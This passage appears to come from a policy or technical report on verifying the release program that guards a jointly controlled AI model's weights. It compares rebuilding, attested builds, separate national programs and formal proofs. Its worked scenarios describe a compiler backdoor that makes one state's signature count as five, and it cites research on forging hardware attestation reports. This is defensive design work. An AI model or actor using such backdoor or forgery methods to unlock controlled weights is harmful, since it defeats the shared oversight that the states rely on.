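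For the witnessed rebuild, the commission could buy 20 ordinary computers from shops in a neutral country and pick two by lot. Each delegation would bring its own copy of the inputs, check the hashes, watch every command and leave with a copy of the result. The delegations could take the other computers home and dismantle them to look for tampering. A plain meeting room would be enough, because the release program contains no secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, but such a centre is meant for confidential computations and would be far harder to build.

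A witnessed rebuild shows what the agreed inputs produce on those computers. It cannot expose a backdoor in the shared compiler.

### One innocent mismatch and one attack

Suppose four states match version 12 of the release program, but the other three all get the same different hash. Version 12 needs five matches, so version 11 keeps running. The three states send their files and hash lists the next day. Repeat builds give the same results, so the cause is not random.

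On day 4, the engineers find that the builds first differ at a step where one tool divides its work among the computer's processor cores. The three states have newer computers with more cores, so the tool joins the pieces in a different order on their machines. The engineers specify a fixed number of cores in the manifest, and all seven states then reproduce the build team's file exactly. Operators install version 12 on day 6. The fault was in the manifest, not in any state's conduct, and nobody has had to travel.

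Version 13 repairs a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so the states skip the three-day delay. States 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 report a match, and operators install the program. States 2 and 6 report a different hash, which is again the same for both, and extra monitoring begins.

Engineers compare the two files the next day. The running program's signature-counting function has extra instructions that count State 5's signature as five. The states suspend the program. On day 3, States 1, 3 and 4 repeat their builds on new computers and get the same file as States 2 and 6. All three had broken the rules by hiring the same contractor to set up their original machines. The states then stop the model everywhere.

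States 5 and 7 still insist they matched. The witnessed rebuild on day 12 produces the same file that States 2 and 6 had. State 5 says somebody planted its key to frame it, and that the contractor's malware may have reached its machines too. It refuses to hand over its build disks.

The engineers can be certain that the binary is false and that five states signed reports that the agreed inputs do not support, but not who planted the backdoor. State 5 had the most to gain, because only it could sign with that key, but a state that wanted to break up the agreement might also have chosen State 5's key. The report should keep these findings separate, so that readers who are unsure about the culprit do not also doubt the facts about the file.

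The states also have to generate a new key, encrypt the weights again and check every release since installation. If the program released the old key to State 5 during that first day, State 5 may already have a copy of the weights, and the new key will not help. Even a one-day delay would have exposed the extra instructions before installation. An attacker will therefore prefer to hide instructions in urgent fixes, so the states should be reluctant to waive the delay completely.

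### Stalling, refusals and secrets

A state can invent a mismatch to delay a version it dislikes. Requiring it to submit the file it built makes this harder, but the state could slightly alter its own build and submit the result. The joint search would then find the altered step, and if the state cannot repeat its result in front of witnesses, the complaint fails. The delay might last a week or two instead of indefinitely.

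The chemical weapons treaty also guards against abuse by letting the Council stop an inspection that is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. The Council can also consider making a state that abused the right to request inspections pay some of the cost. The seven states should be careful with the power to stop inspections, because a majority could use it to silence the only state with a clean machine.

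A budget for repeated faults is safer. Cankaya proposes one because each deliberate failure of a device in the MIRI design could leak one bit of secret information. The release program has no secrets to leak, but a budget would still limit stalling. Suppose the states rebuild 12 releases a year and each state has an independent 2% chance of an innocent mismatch on each release.

| Mismatches by one state in a year | Chance if all are innocent |
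|---|---|
| At least 1 | 22% |
| At least 2 | 2.3% |
| At least 3 | 0.15% |

If the budget allows two mismatches a year, an honest state will exceed it about once in 650 years. Mismatches that engineers trace to the manifest should not count. A state that exceeds its budget could lose its vote on new versions until it passes a set of test builds, much like a suspended OPCW laboratory. It should keep the right to publish its results and demand a witnessed rebuild, because it may be the state telling the truth.

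The states also need a rule for refusals like State 5's. A state may have a good reason to withhold a build disk, since the disk could reveal the layout of a government network or the secret compiler the state uses for DDC. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. The simplest rule is to count a report of a match or a mismatch only if the state will share the records behind it.

That rule is fair only if honest states can comply without exposing other secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect sensitive information unrelated to the treaty, but the state must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. For software, the best protection is to use build computers that have never held any other data. Engineers can also disclose records in stages, first the hashes, then the files from the disputed step, and the whole disk only if these do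 not settle the matter.

Details of a suspected backdoor need more protection than build records do. Publishing those details while the program is still running would show outsiders how to attack it. The states should share them among themselves and wait to publish until operators have replaced the program.

### Deterring a state that fears being caught

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe an attacker who will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, whereas designers of secure systems often assume one who will try anything. They think this description fits many companies and governments, because being caught would be too embarrassing. A system only has to catch each of this attacker's attempts with at least some probability ε, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor.

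Their own method lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct. This catches cheating half the time with two copies and 90% of the time with ten, for a modest amount of extra work.

How high ε must be depends on the stakes. If a state would gain *G* from a successful attack and lose *P* if caught, cheating does not pay on average when

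ε > *G* / (*G* + *P*).

ε has to be above 50% if the gain and the penalty are equal, and above 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty.

Each of the seven states is penalized only if the others conclude that it cheated, so detecting a false binary is not enough. Suppose that rebuilding exposes 95% of attacks but investigators identify the culprit in only 10% of those cases. The chance of being penalized is then 9.5%. If investigators identified the culprit in 60% of those cases, the chance would be 57%, enough to deter an attack when the gain equals the penalty. Perfect detection without better investigation would raise the chance only from 9.5% to 10%. Keeping records and investigating well can therefore deter attacks more than adding rebuilders.

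Aumann and Lindell also require that the system never accuse an honest party. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later paper on the same idea, describes a method that gives the honest party a certificate that can convince outsiders of the cheating. The honest party can publish the certificate without revealing its own secrets, and a dishonest party cannot forge one to frame someone else. The paper argues that cheats fear public humiliation or legal consequences so much that even a small chance of detection may be enough to deter them.

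Signed lists of intermediate hashes would give the states something similar. If a state signed the wrong output for a build step, anyone with the inputs could rerun the step and prove it. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that an honest party's computer follows the rules exactly, so it treats any deviation as cheating. A real government can be honest and still have malware on its build machine, as States 1, 3 and 4 did, so the signature would prove only that its report was wrong, not that it lied.

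It therefore makes sense to set modest, automatic penalties for faults that engineers can prove, such as a signed result that nobody can reproduce, and to increase them for repeated faults. Each state would then have a reason to look after its machines, whatever its intentions. Severe penalties such as sanctions should require evidence of intent.

Deterrence is weakest when one successful attack would be decisive. A government that expects a copy of the weights to give it a lasting military advantage may accept a high risk of exposure, and it can rehearse the attack in secret on a replica of the control system until it is confident the attack will work. No penalty the states could credibly threaten would be large enough to deter such a government, so they would have to rely on the delay before installation and on a quick suspension.

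## Alternatives to rebuilding one shared binary

Rebuilding works only if seven builds produce identical bytes. The states could avoid that requirement by using protected hardware to attest to a single build, running seven different programs and comparing their answers, proving mathematically what a binary does, or watching one build together.

### Attested builds

In an attested build, the compiler runs once inside a trusted execution environment, and the processor signs a record of what went in and what came out. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe an open-source system of this kind from the company Confidential.ai. It would build the release program roughly like this:

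1. A state asks for a build of one exact version of the source and sends a random number with the request.
2. The host computer starts a fresh virtual machine in the protected environment. The processor hashes everything this machine loads, including Kettle itself, into a single measurement.
3. Kettle fetches the source and libraries and checks them against hashes fixed in advance.
4. It runs the ordinary build and hashes the result.
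5. It writes the hashes of the source, libraries, tools and result into a record. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the record and the state's random number.

Anyone can then check one signature and compare a few hashes. Nobody repeats the build, so a stray timestamp does no harm.

Arko and Asad give no timings, but *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for an earlier prototype on Amazon's protected machines. The prototype built eleven programs, including five Debian packages that were still not reproducible.

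| | Ordinary server | Protected machine | With stricter isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven programs | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| The Clang compiler alone | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |

Starting the protected machine added about 42 seconds to each build. For a program as small as the release program, that would be most of the extra time.

The processor measures only what a machine loads at startup, so a hostile build script could later take over the machine and falsify the record. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore run the build in a sandbox inside the protected machine and keep the record outside the sandbox. Kettle does not have this sandbox yet, though Arko and Asad list it as a possible improvement. Rival states would need it, since one of them may have written the script.

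Attested builds also do not remove the need to rebuild software. A state can recognize a genuine Kettle machine only by its measurement, so it has to rebuild Kettle's system image and compute the measurement itself. That image includes a whole operating system and is much larger than the release program. Kettle's developers publish what a state needs to reproduce it, but this is unusual. Ten of the twelve developers of protected software whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed neither prioritized reproducibility nor considered it during development.

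The method is most useful when the source is secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies it to private code, giving the verifier a hash of the source and a measurement of the binary but neither file. All seven states can read the release program's source, so they gain little from this secrecy. The method could help with a supplier's driver whose code only one auditor may see.

The main weakness is that the states would have to trust AMD or Intel, which are both American. Few governments are inclined to do that. The United States, for example, was considering a ban on Chinese networking technology in data centres, as Morales reported in *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026).

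The hardware has also failed in practice. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, and could then sign any report they liked. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that software alone could forge valid reports for one generation of AMD processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that physical attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so tightly guarded data centres resist them better. But the state that guards the data centre may be the attacker, and Kettle's design explicitly does not cover physical attacks by whoever operates the hardware.

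Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on protected machines from several makers. If all the machines produce the same hash, the result is sound as long as at least one maker's hardware is sound. The states would still have to make the build reproducible first, so this supplements rebuilding rather than replacing it.

A report signed by the processor that ran a build would give rival states evidence that the build took place. A state can copy a published hash without building anything, but it cannot reuse an old report if each one must contain a new random number. A hostile state could extract the key from its own processor and forge the report, but a state that only wanted to avoid the work would find it easier to run the build.

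### Separate national programs

The states could also each write their own program and compare what the programs do. Cankaya proposes this in the MIRI design for auditing AI computations. The inspected data centre holds at least three computers, including one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. They have different hardware, software and supply chains. Glass-fiber splitters with no electronics copy each input to every computer. Each computer repeats the AI computation and checks it against the rules. If their answers differ, no result leaves the room and an investigation starts.

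Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers whose outputs must agree, although Cankaya notes that this is mostly to protect against accidental faults rather than attacks.

For the jointly controlled model, each government could hold one share of the decryption key and write its own program to guard that share. The program would release the share only after verifying five signatures. With a standard technique called secret sharing, any five shares can reconstruct the key, and four reveal nothing about it. A backdoor in one government's program would then expose only one share.

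One shared program would remain, because some machine has to combine the key shares and decrypt the weights. That machine would have the whole key, so the states would still want to rebuild its software.

The seven programs are different and have different hashes, so comparing hashes at build time would be pointless. The mismatch appears later, when the programs answer the same request differently. Suppose two governments' signing keys expire at midnight, and a request with five signatures arrives at exactly midnight. Three programs accept all five signatures, and four treat two of them as expired. Only three programs release their shares, so the model stays locked. The programs disagree because the specification did not define whether a key is still valid at the moment it expires, not because anyone cheated.

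Something similar happened in November 2016 to Ethereum, a blockchain that people can run with any of several separately written programs. Two of these, Geth and Parity, treated a transaction differently, and the network split until the developers issued a fix.

Such a dispute is also harder to investigate, because the programs have no steps in common and engineers cannot search for the first one that diverges. They can only compare each program with the specification, and if the specification does not cover the disputed behavior, the governments have to negotiate.

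| | One shared binary | Seven national programs |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one program | Affects every state | Exposes one share |
| A mistake that all the authors make | Affects every state | Affects every state |
| Cost | One program to write and review, seven rebuilds | Seven programs to write, review and repair |
| False alarms | Mostly before installation | On any request, while users wait |

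The national programs are safer than one shared binary to the extent that their authors make different mistakes. Suppose that any program has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker unlock the key or key share it guards. With one shared binary, the risk to the key is 1%. With seven programs whose flaws are independent, the risk is about 2 in a billion, because at least five must be flawed. But separate authors do repeat one another's mistakes. If a tenth of each program's risk comes from a mistake they all make, the risk to the key rises to about 1 in 1,000. That is still ten times lower than with the shared binary, an improvement well worth having.

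The number of false alarms depends on how many releases and requests there are. With 12 releases a year and a 2% chance of an innocent mismatch for each of seven states, rebuilding produces about 1.7 false alarms a year. If the national programs disagree by accident on one request in 10,000 and handle 100 requests a day, they produce about 3.7 a year. The states could find many of these disagreements in advance by feeding millions of generated requests, including some at exactly midnight, to all seven programs and comparing the answers.

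AI coding agents have made it cheap to write seven small programs, but hosting them costs more because each government needs its own guarded computer. Cankaya thinks the auditing room could be as small as three server racks and wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

### Proving what the binary does

If the states could prove that a binary follows the five-signature rule, it would not matter who compiled it or whether anyone could reproduce it. Researchers have used two main methods to prove that machine code preserves the behavior of its source code.

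One alternative is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, comes with a computer-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source does. The compiler supports almost all of C. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. After about six processor-years of testing CompCert, they had found no mistranslation in the parts that the proof covers.

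CompCert's proof does not cover the assembler, the linker or, as Silva and Pereira warned, tampering with the compiler's own binary. The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a different language, closed part of this gap by running the compiler on its own source inside the proof system. Their theorem therefore also covers the compiler's machine code.

The other way is to check the compiled output and ignore how the compiler works. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had proved by 2009 that about 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The proof took some 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended it to the binary:

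1. One tool turned each C function into logical formulas, using a precise definition of the C language.
2. Another did the same for the matching machine code, using a precise model of the ARM processor.
3. Automatic solvers checked that the machine code did only what the C function allowed.

The kernel had by then grown to about 9,500 lines, and the compiler was an ordinary copy of GCC. If a subverted compiler changed the release program to count one signature as five, step 3 would fail, even if all seven states had used that compiler and their builds matched. The seL4 result did not cover hand-written assembly code or the operations that control hardware directly. It also depends on the solvers, the definition of C and the processor model, and it assumes the real chip behaves like the model.

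For the release program, the states would also have to write the rule down exactly. Let *V*(*r*) be the set of governments with a valid signature on request *r*. The rule is then

release(*r*) ⇒ |*V*(*r*)| ≥ 5.

The formula means that the program releases the key only if at least five different governments have signed. If its author mistakenly counted signatures instead of governments, a program that released the key after one government signed five times could still be proved correct. The formula is also incomplete, because a program could satisfy it and still write the key to a log file. The states would have to debate the specification as carefully as the source code.

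Until recently, writing proofs took too much work for most projects to use this method. By 2026, AI systems were writing long computer-checked proofs of hard research mathematics, and proving a few hundred lines of signature-counting code correct should be much easier. The 20 person-years for seL4 are therefore a poor guide to how much work the states would need to do now. Most of the remaining work is in the specification and the models of the programming language and processor, which people still have to read and agree on.

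The states do not need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a small program can check every step. A flawed checker could accept a false proof, so each state should write its own checker and run it at home.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores a different kind of proof, in which whoever runs the compiler also produces a short cryptographic certificate that this compiler turned this source into this binary. Others can check the certificate without repeating the build or trusting a chip maker. So far this is a proof of concept with a small C compiler, ChibiCC. A subverted compiler would also get a valid certificate, so the states would still need diverse double-compiling (DDC) to check the compiler.

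### One build that everyone watches

The states could also meet and compile each new version of the release program together on one new computer, much as they would for a witnessed rebuild in a dispute. The build would not have to be reproducible, a state with no facility of its own could take part on equal terms, and nobody could report a build that never happened.

Delegations watching a build on one shared computer can't see what its processor is doing. Seven delegations watching the screen would not have noticed the SolarWinds malware swapping a source file during the build. A backdoor in the shared computer would affect every state, whereas with separate rebuilds an attacker would at least have to compromise several different machines.

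Delegations could build on several computers and compare the results, but that requires a reproducible build, which each state could run at home instead. Without a reproducible build, nobody can check the result later, so a state that joined the agreement after two years would have only the video and the word of the people who were there.

If seven delegations each sent three experts to each of 12 releases a year, the states would also have to pay for 252 trips a year. Every urgent fix would have to wait for the experts to arrive.

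CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads, is a partial precedent from arms control. As Cankaya describes it, CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely, and it shows inspectors only a yes-or-no result. A joint build would be more convincing on a similarly simple computer, and even a slow one might be fast enough because the release program is small.

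### Which combinations make sense

| Method | What the states must trust | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuilding | The reviewed source, the compiler and their own machines | Changes made between source and binary | Making the build reproducible and running seven facilities |
| Attested build | The chip maker, the site's guards and the compiler | Tampering by anyone who cannot break the chip | Builds 14% to 62% longer, plus rebuilding the protected system image |
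| National programs | That no five programs have the same flaw | Flaws and backdoors that make the programs disagree | Seven programs, and disputes while users wait |
| Proof about the binary | The specification, the models and the proof checker | Compiler bugs, backdoors and source errors that break the stated rule | Expert time, and only small programs are practical |
| Witnessed build | One computer and the compiler | Wrong inputs and open tampering | Travel for every release |

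Rebuilding and proof are the best pair of methods for checking the release program. A proof can catch an error in the source or a backdoor inserted by the compiler, both of which every honest rebuild would reproduce. Rebuilding covers the entire file, including libraries that the proof may leave out. A proof would also help after a mismatch, because engineers could check whether the deployed binary still obeys the five-signature rule, but this check would not show that code outside the proof is safe.

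If the states have the resources to do more, they should guard the key shares with national programs and rebuild only the program that combines the shares. This protects best against a backdoor in the counting code, and the model's weights are valuable enough to justify it. The states would have to accept that an ambiguous rule will sometimes keep the model locked.

Attested builds are best for outsiders, such as a company that runs a data centre but may not see the source. The seven governments could also require them as evidence that a state repeating an old build actually did the work. An attested build should not count as one of the five matches on its own, because anyone with one stolen signing key could forge any number of attestations. A witnessed build makes most sense for the shared compiler, which the states will seldom change and must get right before anything else.
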